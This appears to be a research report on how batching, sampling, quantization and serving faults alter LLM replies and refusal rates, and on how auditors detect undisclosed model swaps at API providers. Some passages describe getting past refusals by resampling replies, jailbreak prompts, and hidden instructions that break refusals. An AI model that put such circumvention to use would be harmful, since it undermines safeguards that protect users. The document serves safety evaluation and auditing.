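| Model | AIME'24 accuracy (points) | MATH500 accuracy (points) | AIME'24 reply length (tokens) | MATH500 reply length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
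| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

The top two models are reasoning models, and Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. Longer replies have more chances to diverge and can differ more in length. In FP32, each of the four models had the same AIME'24 score and reply length in every configuration.

A spread of 9 points sounds as if some machines make the model better at mathematics, but it could easily be luck. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of

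√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9.1 points

The configurations therefore differ about as much as we would expect from chance. On the much larger MATH500, the same model's spread is only about five problems out of 500.

Another of Yuan and colleagues' experiments helps to separate luck from lasting differences. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 in six configurations, which varied the batch size and number of processors, and averaged over repeated attempts at each AIME'24 problem. These are the standard deviations across configurations in BF16:

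| Model | 16 attempts per problem (points) | 64 attempts per problem (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.42 |

As the number of attempts increased, the spread between configurations shrank in all four models and ended below one point. A consistent advantage for one configuration would have persisted, so any lasting difference in accuracy between these configurations must be small. The experiment didn't compare types of processor or directly test refusal.

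Calculating in FP32 makes replies nearly identical even across different hardware, which batch-invariant code isn't designed to do. But FP32 doubles the memory and time required, so Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights at 16 bits and converting them to 32 only for each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged.

### Batching and refusal

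Most of this research concerns text and accuracy. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching also changes refusals. The initial test ran three models of one to three billion parameters with greedy decoding, in batches of 1 to 32 requests. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks and social bias, and ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions served as a control.

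An automatic scorer found label flips in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the control comparisons. Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as refusals that the model had reworded. Correcting for these errors lowers the safety rate to about 0.16%, or one comparison in 600. This is close to the uncorrected control rate, so the scorer's results aren't good evidence that batching affects safety more than ability. Only one person reviewed the flips, so the correction is approximate.

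Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models. Overall, safety flips were about as common as control flips (a ratio of 0.94). The type of safety training didn't predict a model's rate, but models whose text changed more often under batching also tended to have more safety flips (r = 0.909). These rates come from automatic scoring alone. If scoring errors made up the same share of flips as in the initial test, the highest rate would be about 0.6%.

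Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. The test showed no overall effect, but it could detect only shifts of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

The flips had no common direction across the three tests:

| Test | Flips towards unsafe replies | Flips towards safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, after correcting the scorer | 26 | 18 |
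| 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Different requests in the batch | 28 | 3 |

The 26-to-18 split could easily be chance. The other two splits are more lopsided, but the flips may not be independent. The 28-to-3 split comes from three kinds of batch with roughly ten flips each, so the same ten or so borderline prompts may have flipped in all three. The 15-model test may likewise count the same prompt more than once, at different batch sizes.

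Even if the lean in the 15-model test is real, it is very small. The flips towards safety outnumber the others by 78, which would be a shift of about 0.1 percentage points if half of the 127,224 records were safety prompts. By comparison, 4-bit rounding shifted compliance by 10.3 points in Kaya's test of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar also considers quantization the larger risk and recommends testing for it before testing for batching effects.

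In the last experiment, Kadadekar took 55 comparisons in which the automatic scorer had found a flip and reran them on an H100 graphics processor. Twenty-two labels flipped with ordinary vLLM, while no labels or reply text changed in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. This difference shows that the order of addition caused these flips, at least for three small models on one serving stack. The rate of 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes refusals, because Kadadekar chose comparisons that had flipped before.

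### Flips from ordinary sampling

Most people don't use greedy decoding, so the deliberate randomness of sampling adds to these effects. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often it changes refusals. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, five times at each. A language model labelled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose replies did not all get the same label:

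| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Flips at temperature 0 must come from the serving stack or the judge. Larsen ran the models in vLLM with batches of 32 and no deterministic settings. All five replies were identical for 73.4% of the requests to Llama but only 17.6% of those to Qwen 2.5. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies for 9 Qwen requests, so it caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0.

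These percentages are not directly comparable with Kadadekar's, because five replies have more chances to disagree than two. For Llama, however, Larsen also reports that, with a different judge assigning the labels, a single reply got the most common label of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. It follows that two replies to the same request would get different labels about 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 13% to 19% at temperature 1.

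So sampling at temperature 1 flips labels at least five times as often as the serving stack and any judge noise do together. The 2% is near the top of Kadadekar's uncorrected range and well above the corrected 0.16%. Part of that gap may come from Larsen's separate label for partial compliance, which makes a small change in a reply more likely to flip the label. The prompts also differ, since Larsen's include many requests for copyrighted text. Of those, 89% had unstable labels, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

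A persistent user can also get around some refusals easily by sampling more replies. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. For the typical request in this group, Larsen estimates that a user would need only two attempts to get such a reply. Looking for a server that rounds differently would be much less effective.

### What changes per request and what stays with the stack

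The causes of these differences last for different lengths of time:

| Cause | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | One reply |
| Batch size and the division of a prompt into chunks | Changes with the load |
| Reuse of stored values | Until the server discards them |
| Type and number of processors, software version, number format | Until the operator changes them |

Batch-invariant code addresses only the causes of variation that change with load or the server's recent history. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover other hardware, software versions, number formats or ways of dividing a model among processors, and Qin and colleagues set similar limits. Two deterministic servers running the same weights can therefore still produce different outputs from the same input.

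Deterministic serving can turn transient variation into persistent variation. When two tokens are nearly tied, an ordinary server may pick either one depending on the load, but a deterministic server picks the same one every time. One deterministic server might always write that Feynman was born in Queens, while another with different processors always writes New York City. A borderline refusal could also become fixed in this way, and every user of that server would then get the same outcome.

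That wouldn't necessarily make one server more permissive than another, because flips in opposite directions should mostly cancel out. But each stack has its own fixed order of addition, so they may not cancel completely. None of these experiments measured refusal rates on two fixed stacks with enough prompts to detect a shift of a few tenths of a point.

Other choices that operators make, such as quantizing the KV cache, can have much larger lasting effects.

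## Observations of models served to the public

Most people use large models on a company's servers, where they cannot see the weights or the software. But if the weights are public, an outsider can run a reference copy and compare its replies with those of the service.

Checking for identical replies doesn't work as a test of whether a service runs the same model as a reference copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 requests to several services with greedy decoding, and the output never exactly matched that of their own copies. Ordinary differences between serving stacks could easily explain this. A useful test therefore has to compare how often each copy gives various replies.

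### A test that counts matching tokens

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a service runs the same model as a reference copy. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both, with sampling turned on so that the replies vary. The test then counts the positions where two replies have the same token. If the models are the same, a service reply and a reference reply should match at about as many positions as two reference replies do.

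Suppose the auditor asks for a four-word description of Paris and gets two replies from each copy (treating each word as a token):

- Reference: "Paris is very old" and "Paris is quite large"
- Service: "The city is old" and "The city is big"

The two reference replies match in two positions and the two service replies in three. Of the four pairs that combine a reference reply with a service reply, only "Paris is very old" and "The city is old" match anywhere, in one position, so the average is 0.25. The word "is" appears in every reply but doesn't count across the groups, because its position differs. The distance between the two copies, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

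MMD = (matches within reference) + (matches within service) − 2 × (matches between them)

= 2 + 3 − 2 × 0.25 = 4.5

For two identical copies, the result would average zero. To check whether 4.5 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups and recalculate. The only two other ways to split these four replies into pairs give −1.5 and −3. The real split gives the largest of the three values, so its p-value (the share of splits with a result at least as large) is 1/3, and four replies are too few to rule out chance.

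In their main trials, Gao and colleagues used 250 replies from each copy, ten for each of 25 prompts, and compared only replies to the same prompt. They made known changes to five models, such as quantizing them or adding a hidden statistical watermark to their text. The test detected the typical change 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one, which is useful if an auditor wants to ignore very small rounding errors.

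### Llama services in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints across four Llama models and nine companies. An endpoint is one model offered by one company. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies serve today.

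Some of the differences were larger than substituting another model would have caused. On Wikipedia text, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from the reference, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity may still have been running the same weights, because its replies seemed less varied than the reference's, and a lower sampling temperature could cause that.

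At the time, only two of the companies disclosed changes that could alter a model's replies. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together quantized models. But Together's endpoints passed every test, so either Together hadn't quantized those models or the change was too small to detect. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.

### Detecting a quantized build

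Cai and colleagues were more pessimistic about detecting quantization from text. They trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit builds, and every classifier performed at about chance level. On smaller models, the token-matching test detected 8-bit rounding less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when a fifth of a service's replies came from the 8-bit build, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that used only the original model.

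Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service:

1. Send a prompt once to the service and 100 times to the reference copy.
2. Score each reply by how far down the reference model's list its tokens were, on average. (The score uses the logarithm of each token's rank.)
3. Find where the service's reply falls among the 100 reference replies. If its score is higher than 73 of theirs, its position is 0.73.
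4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs a damaged build, its replies will tend to contain tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, and the positions will cluster near 1. The prompts can be ordinary user requests and don't repeat, so a dishonest company can't easily recognise the audit and use the genuine model to answer it.

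Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a quantized build from none to all. The table gives the average chance of detection over that range:

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, token matching | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, token matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

Both tests allow a 5% false alarm rate, and they flag the 8-bit builds little more often than that. This matters less for refusal, because Kaya found no significant shift in refusal at 8 bits. But the tests can also miss 4-bit builds, depending on the prompts. On programming prompts, the rank test's average detection rate for 4-bit Gemma fell to 14%.

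*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise concludes that the detectability of 4-bit rounding depends on the model and the prompts. It also estimates how many requests an audit needs. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the quantized build, and a share *q* of that build's replies gives it away, then the number of requests needed for a chance *δ* of missing it is about

n = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

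For example, if the auditor can recognize 2% of the quantized build's replies as ones the original never produces, they need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of detecting the build. If the company sends only a tenth of requests to that build, the auditor needs about 1,500.

### False alarms from honest services

A test can also raise an alarm when the weights are what the company claims. Zhu and colleagues tried their rank test and the token-matching test on several live services. Both tests usually flagged Llama 3.2 3B on Nebius and on Novita as different from the reference. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, token matching raised an alarm in every trial, while the rank test did so in only 19%. Token matching here compared individual characters, and a missing space at the start of each reply moved every later character out of position. When the researchers restored the space, token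 matching's alarm rate fell to 21%.

Changing the graphics processor had much less effect. When Zhu and colleagues compared their own copies of the three models on two types of processor, the rank test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. The type of processor alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences on Nebius and Novita.

*API-TAIL* (2026) discusses honest differences more generally. Companies choose their own default temperature, discourage repetition to different degrees, and sometimes add instructions before the user's prompt, usually without documenting it. The developer of Qwen apparently discourages repetition on its own service, so even the official endpoint can differ from a plain copy of the weights.

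The test measures how surprising each reply is to the claimed model, where surprise is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. It compares the total with what the model would expect:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

It then finds the temperature at which the z values of all the replies are centred on zero, which removes most of the effect of a company's settings. Finally, it counts the replies whose z is still above 3. If a company secretly sends some requests to another model, some of that model's replies should remain surprising at any temperature. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

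The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, and it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of the audits of each endpoint. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. After the researchers recalibrated the two older tests to accept the same range of legitimate settings, neither ever detected a 10% substitution on short replies.

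In the 2024 study, eleven endpoints gave measurably different text, but Gao and colleagues allowed only for differences in precision, so some of the eleven may have had the right weights and unusual settings. Different weights and unusual settings would both be persistent variation. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) similarly distinguishes between honest services that use other software, services that quantize the model without disclosing it, and services that substitute another model.

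The newer test counts 8-bit and 4-bit builds as legitimate, so it mainly detects different models, and passing it isn't evidence that a service runs the original 16-bit weights. Endpoints that advertise 4-bit weights almost always passed on short replies. On long replies, the three Qwen endpoints still passed, but the five Gemma endpoints triggered an alarm in 2% to 53% of audits. Four of those five also ignored the requested temperature, so quantization may not be the cause of the alarms.

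### Several builds in use at once

Customers who ask for the same model get different builds from different companies, and some of this variation is visible without a test because many companies state the precision of their weights. *API-TAIL* lists 37 endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Fifteen are advertised with 8-bit weights, eight with 4-bit and four with 16-bit, while the other ten have no stated precision.

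*Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 endpoints for 14 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. Prices for one model differed by up to thirty times. The audit compared each endpoint's one-word answers with those of other companies serving the same model, and it cost $7.20 in total.

Testing the same endpoint repeatedly can show how long a particular version stays in use. Some services report token probabilities, where small changes show up sooner than in the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports three changes in a DeepSeek model on Fireworks between June and December 2025, and one in GPT-4o on Azure over the same months. Three changes in about half a year would average more than a month apart, so differences of this kind can last for weeks.

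The records don't show what the companies changed. One detected change, on a service called Chutes, altered the decoded tokens but not their probabilities. It probably came from a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back.

### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, publishes its own tests of the companies that serve them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across these companies. The test covers tool calls, which are instructions a model generates for other software to carry out, such as running a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a service and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's official service.

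Moonshot competes with these companies, so it has an interest in publicising their faults. But an engineer who ran the test on vLLM also saw a large difference, and describes the search for its causes in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot's official service produced 1,286 valid tool calls on about 4,000 requests, while Kimi K2 on vLLM at first produced 218.

The engineer found three causes:

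- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the user's text.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM changed its format, and fragments of code ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM rejected otherwise valid tool calls if their labels were slightly irregular.

After repairs, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls, but vLLM didn't.

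None of these faults came from rounding. A missing marker was also one possible explanation for the largest losses of refusal in Kadadekar's audit. The Kimi case makes that explanation more plausible, because a widely used serving program made this mistake without showing an error message.

Moonshot's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant portion of reported problems to wrong decoding settings. Even so, it describes a "widespread" gap between Moonshot's own service and those of the various companies Moonshot tested. Moonshot's newer checks include a long mathematics test meant to reveal quantization damage and KV cache faults, but the account doesn't report how much of the gap comes from either.

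### What the audits leave open about refusal

The live audits by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues used ordinary text, such as encyclopaedia passages, user conversations and programming tasks, so we can't infer from their results whether any service refused fewer harmful requests. A company can add a space to every reply without affecting refusals, and a comparison of Wikipedia text might miss a small change in how often a model refuses.

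The method of Gao and colleagues could measure refusal directly. Instead of matching tokens, an auditor would label each reply 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise. For one prompt, the distance becomes

MMD = (p − q)²

where *p* and *q* are the chances that the reference and the service refuse. If the reference refuses a prompt 90% of the time and the service 70%, the distance is 0.04. Squaring prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling, so the average over prompts would show whether refusals differ at all. The plain average of *p* − *q* would give the shift.

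Even then, the auditor couldn't easily attribute the difference to rounding. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists "safety wrappers" among the things that vary between companies. These are filters or instructions that a company adds around a model, and they can change what it refuses even when the build is the same. In the laboratory, Zhu and colleagues found that hidden instructions designed to break a model's refusals were much easier to detect than quantization, with their rank test scoring at least 86% on the same average measure.

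### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders have no reference copy, and the best evidence comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse replies to some users in August and early September of that year. The company runs Claude on three kinds of processor, and three separate faults overlapped:

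| Fault | Models | Main period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) | Not given |

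The first fault sent short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It affected few users until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among servers made it much more common. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misdirected messages, because the system tended to keep sending a user's messages to the same server. On Amazon's service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it everywhere on 18 September.

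The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. Anthropic attributes this to an optimization meant to make the servers faster, but doesn't mention rounding.

Only the third fault clearly involved numerical precision. The servers calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. For example, BF16 rounds 0.4010 to about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4010 and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the second step rejects the top token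 because it uses the rounded value, 0.4004.

Anthropic had noticed tokens going missing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and at certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. The damage in August therefore came from a software bug that rounding had only indirectly helped to expose. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method and now performs some steps at 32 bits.

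The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, even though the fault stayed in the serving stack for more than a week on Haiku 3.5 and more than two weeks on Opus 3.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. At first it couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in how requests reached the servers.

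So users noticed differences between copies, at least when the errors were obvious. The postmortem doesn't report whether users switched services as a result, or whether any of the faults changed what Claude refused.

Complaints alone are weak evidence of a fault in serving. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in its products, including a lower default for how long Claude reasons, and found that the systems that run the model were unaffected (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

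## Records of descent: which differences reach later models

A change in what one copy refuses affects later models only if they inherit it, which could happen if someone duplicates that copy's file, continues training from its weights, or trains another model on its replies.

### Copying errors

Copying a weights file normally loses nothing. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit almost always changes the code, so software can detect a damaged download and fetch the file again. Without that check, the harm from a flipped bit would depend on its position. In BF16, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.234 changes it by about 0.001, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 8 × 10³⁷, which would probably ruin the model.

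Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss such errors in *AGI and lock in*, which asks whether institutions run by AI could preserve their goals for a very long time. They argue that digital error correction can virtually eliminate small hardware errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a certain bit wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about

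3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues say that people rarely do this, because ordinary hardware is already very reliable.

The error-correction argument assumes that errors are independent, but rounding errors aren't. Three identical processors running the same software drop the same digits, so all three agree on the rounded result. Error correction therefore preserves the rounded weights of a 4-bit build as faithfully as the original weights.

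Hardware errors occur during training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. That is one every nine days, or about one per 400 processor-years, counting only the cases Meta caught. But an error made before release ends up in every copy of the model, so it creates no difference between them. An error during later fine-tuning would affect only the fine-tuned model and its descendants.

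### Rounding a second time

Repeated quantization doesn't have to build up errors either. In the earlier example, 0.234 became 0.2. If someone quantizes the result again with the same method and the same groups, the lowest and highest weights are still −0.6 and 0.9, so the step is still 0.1, and the weight stays at 0.2 no matter how many times they repeat the process.

Converting a build to another format can add a second error. For example, a weight of 0.234 in the original file may be stored as 0.2 in the build. If the new format puts that weight in a group that runs from −0.6 to 1.65 in steps of 0.15, the stored 0.2 rounds to 0.15, while the original 0.234 would have rounded to 0.30. This is a good reason to convert from the original file if it is still available.

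Two people can also make the same build independently. Simple rounding isn't random, so the same version of a tool with the same settings should produce the same file from the same original. AWQ and GPTQ also need the same sample text, and even then a slightly different calculation on another processor could move a borderline weight to the next value.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Descent is harder to trace than copying because each new model differs from its parent. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the tags that developers attach to models on Hugging Face, one of which names the model that a fine-tune came from. They treat the rest of this metadata as something like DNA and call any difference between parent and child a mutation. For a trait that can have several values at once, the formula is

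mutation = 1 − (values in common / all values listed by either model)

If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages, so the mutation is 0.5.

The licence changed in 15.0% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, and the task (such as translation or text generation) changed in 23%. Licences tended to become more permissive. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

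Models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would make them resemble the parent more, since each sibling would accumulate its own changes. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' needs and habits lead siblings to change in the same direction. Part of the resemblance may come from shared software, because about 30% of derived models have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

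However, licence, language and task are labels, and a developer can change them without changing the model's weights. A 4-bit build that refuses ten percentage points more often than its original would normally keep all three labels. We therefore can't use these mutation rates to determine whether child models inherit a tendency to refuse.

The trees are more useful for showing how long lines of descent get. Among fine-tunes, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child links, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. A few models in the full dataset were nearly 40 generations deep. Most lines are short, but heritable differences could accumulate along the long ones.

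### Quantized builds as parents

Laufer and colleagues left quantized builds out of their comparison of relatives because such builds are much less likely to have descendants. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that 99.41% of quantized models had no children in more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face. Their explanation is that unquantized models perform better and that developers usually start from the best model they can get.

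Most models of any kind have no children. Horwitz and colleagues also report that 79% of models belong to groups of childless siblings, so at most 21% of models have a child, compared with 0.59% of quantized models. The two figures may cover somewhat different sets of models, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters.

Even if few quantized builds become parents, those few can have many children. If a site had 100,000 quantized builds, 590 would be parents at this rate, and with 100 children each they would have 59,000 in total. Something like this may be happening. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report in which Unsloth, an account that publishes "quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds", is the third-largest source of derived models, after Qwen and Google. The quoted passage doesn't separate models made from Unsloth's quantized files from those made from its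 other files, so it doesn't show how many descend from 4-bit builds.

The records are also incomplete. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models have a named parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that naming one is optional and that Hugging Face cannot verify the claim. A developer who fine-tunes a 4-bit build might well name the original model as the parent, so the records would show fewer descendants of quantized builds than there are.

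Software that infers missing links doesn't solve this problem. Horwitz and colleagues' program, which compares weights and upload dates, recovered between 79% and 85% of the known links in three families. But it assumes that quantized models have no children, so the trees it produces can't be further evidence that they have none.

Quantized models are hard to count because Hugging Face has no single flag that marks them all. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, therefore searched names and tags for words such as "gguf" and "4bit", while excluding "unquantized". The share of quantized models also varies greatly by type of model. Horwitz and colleagues found that they made up a large proportion of language models but under 0.15% of vision models.

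*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports a fivefold rise in the use of quantization among downloaded models, and a surge in the popularity of organizations that quantize or repackage other people's models. A build can become very common through downloads and still leave almost no descendants.

### What a child keeps from its parent's weights

A model fine-tuned from a quantized build starts with that build's rounding errors. Horwitz and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Most of the errors should therefore remain after fine-tuning.

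The outcome also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. QLoRA leaves the 4-bit weights fixed and trains a small adapter to go with them. If the developer publishes the adapter with the 4-bit weights, the child model keeps the parent's errors exactly. If people combine the adapter with the 16-bit original, those errors disappear. But the adapter may have learned to compensate for some of them, and its corrections would then introduce small errors in the opposite direction.

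Some effects of earlier training survive fine-tuning. Ogawa and colleagues fine-tuned models repeatedly on different tasks and measured the probability each model assigned to the training examples. A child model generally kept its parent's improvement on the examples the parent was trained on, which was enough to identify the right parent 74% of the time across 25 small family trees. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

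But those improvements came from training that targeted the exact examples Ogawa and colleagues tested. Rounding shifts refusal rates by accident and by only a few points, and even light fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals by more than that. The parent's rounding errors could remain in the weights even as larger changes obscure their effect on refusal.

Children can also resemble a quantized build that isn't their parent. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 16-bit original, which moves the weight of 0.234 to 0.235, and then rounds the result with the same tool as before. The new weight also becomes 0.2, so the rounding error is almost the same. If weights are spread evenly between the available values and each one moves by a fraction *x* of a step, the cosine similarity between the old errors and the new ones is

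similarity = 1 − 6x + 6x²

| Movement during fine-tuning (fraction of a step) | Similarity of the rounding errors |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 |

When quantized to 4 bits, a lightly fine-tuned model may get much the same rounding errors as its parent's 4-bit build, and perhaps a similar shift in refusal. This is only an inference from arithmetic, and the real similarity would depend on how unevenly fine-tuning moves the weights. The errors recur because the tool and the starting weights are nearly the same, whether or not anyone liked or even downloaded the parent's 4-bit build.

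### Reinforcement learning with two programs

Even transient differences can affect a later model if a developer trains on the replies. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly use one program to write the replies quickly and another to update the weights. Both programs use the same weights but round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

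The standard method assumes that the model being trained wrote the replies itself. If the writing program gives a token a probability of 50% and the training program gives it 40%, that token will appear in the training data too often. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the token's influence by the ratio of the two probabilities:

weight = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40

Real mismatches are much smaller, but a reply contains many tokens. A ratio of 1.001 at each of 4,096 tokens would multiply to about 60. In practice some ratios are above one and others below, so they partly cancel.

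Thinking Machines tested the effect by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways:

| Training run | Gap between the two programs (KL divergence) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Rose sharply around the time of the collapse | Reward collapsed partway through |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Smooth training |
| Identical calculations in both programs | 0 | Smooth training |

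For the third run, Thinking Machines extended its batch-invariant code so that the two programs gave identical results to the last bit. In the uncorrected run, the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) jumped at around step 318, and the gap between the two programs' results jumped at the same time.

This is the clearest case of a numerical difference between two programs having a large and lasting effect on a model. Developers could hardly miss the collapse, and nobody would release the collapsed model. An ordinary correction also prevented the collapse without making the programs identical. Comparing the two successful runs would be more relevant to inheritance, since they might differ in what they refuse. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it measured reward in mathematics and had one run of each kind.

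A single token changed by rounding is also unlikely to matter much in reinforcement learning, because developers already sample at random so that the model tries different replies. Rounding is more likely to matter if it consistently favours some replies, a bias that importance weighting is meant to correct.

### Training on another model's replies

In distillation, a developer collects replies from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. The dataset preserves the effects of any accident in producing those replies. If a refusal flipped because the server was busy, the resulting reply becomes part of the training data for every student trained on that dataset.

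Such flips are probably rare. In Kadadekar's batching tests, about one safety comparison in 600 showed a real flip. At that rate, a developer who collected 10,000 replies to harmful requests would get about 17 flipped replies, some in each direction. A persistent shift would have a much larger effect. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B had a fulfillment rate on jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points lower than the original's. On 10,000 such prompts, it would give about 1,000 more non-compliant replies, which a student model could learn from directly.

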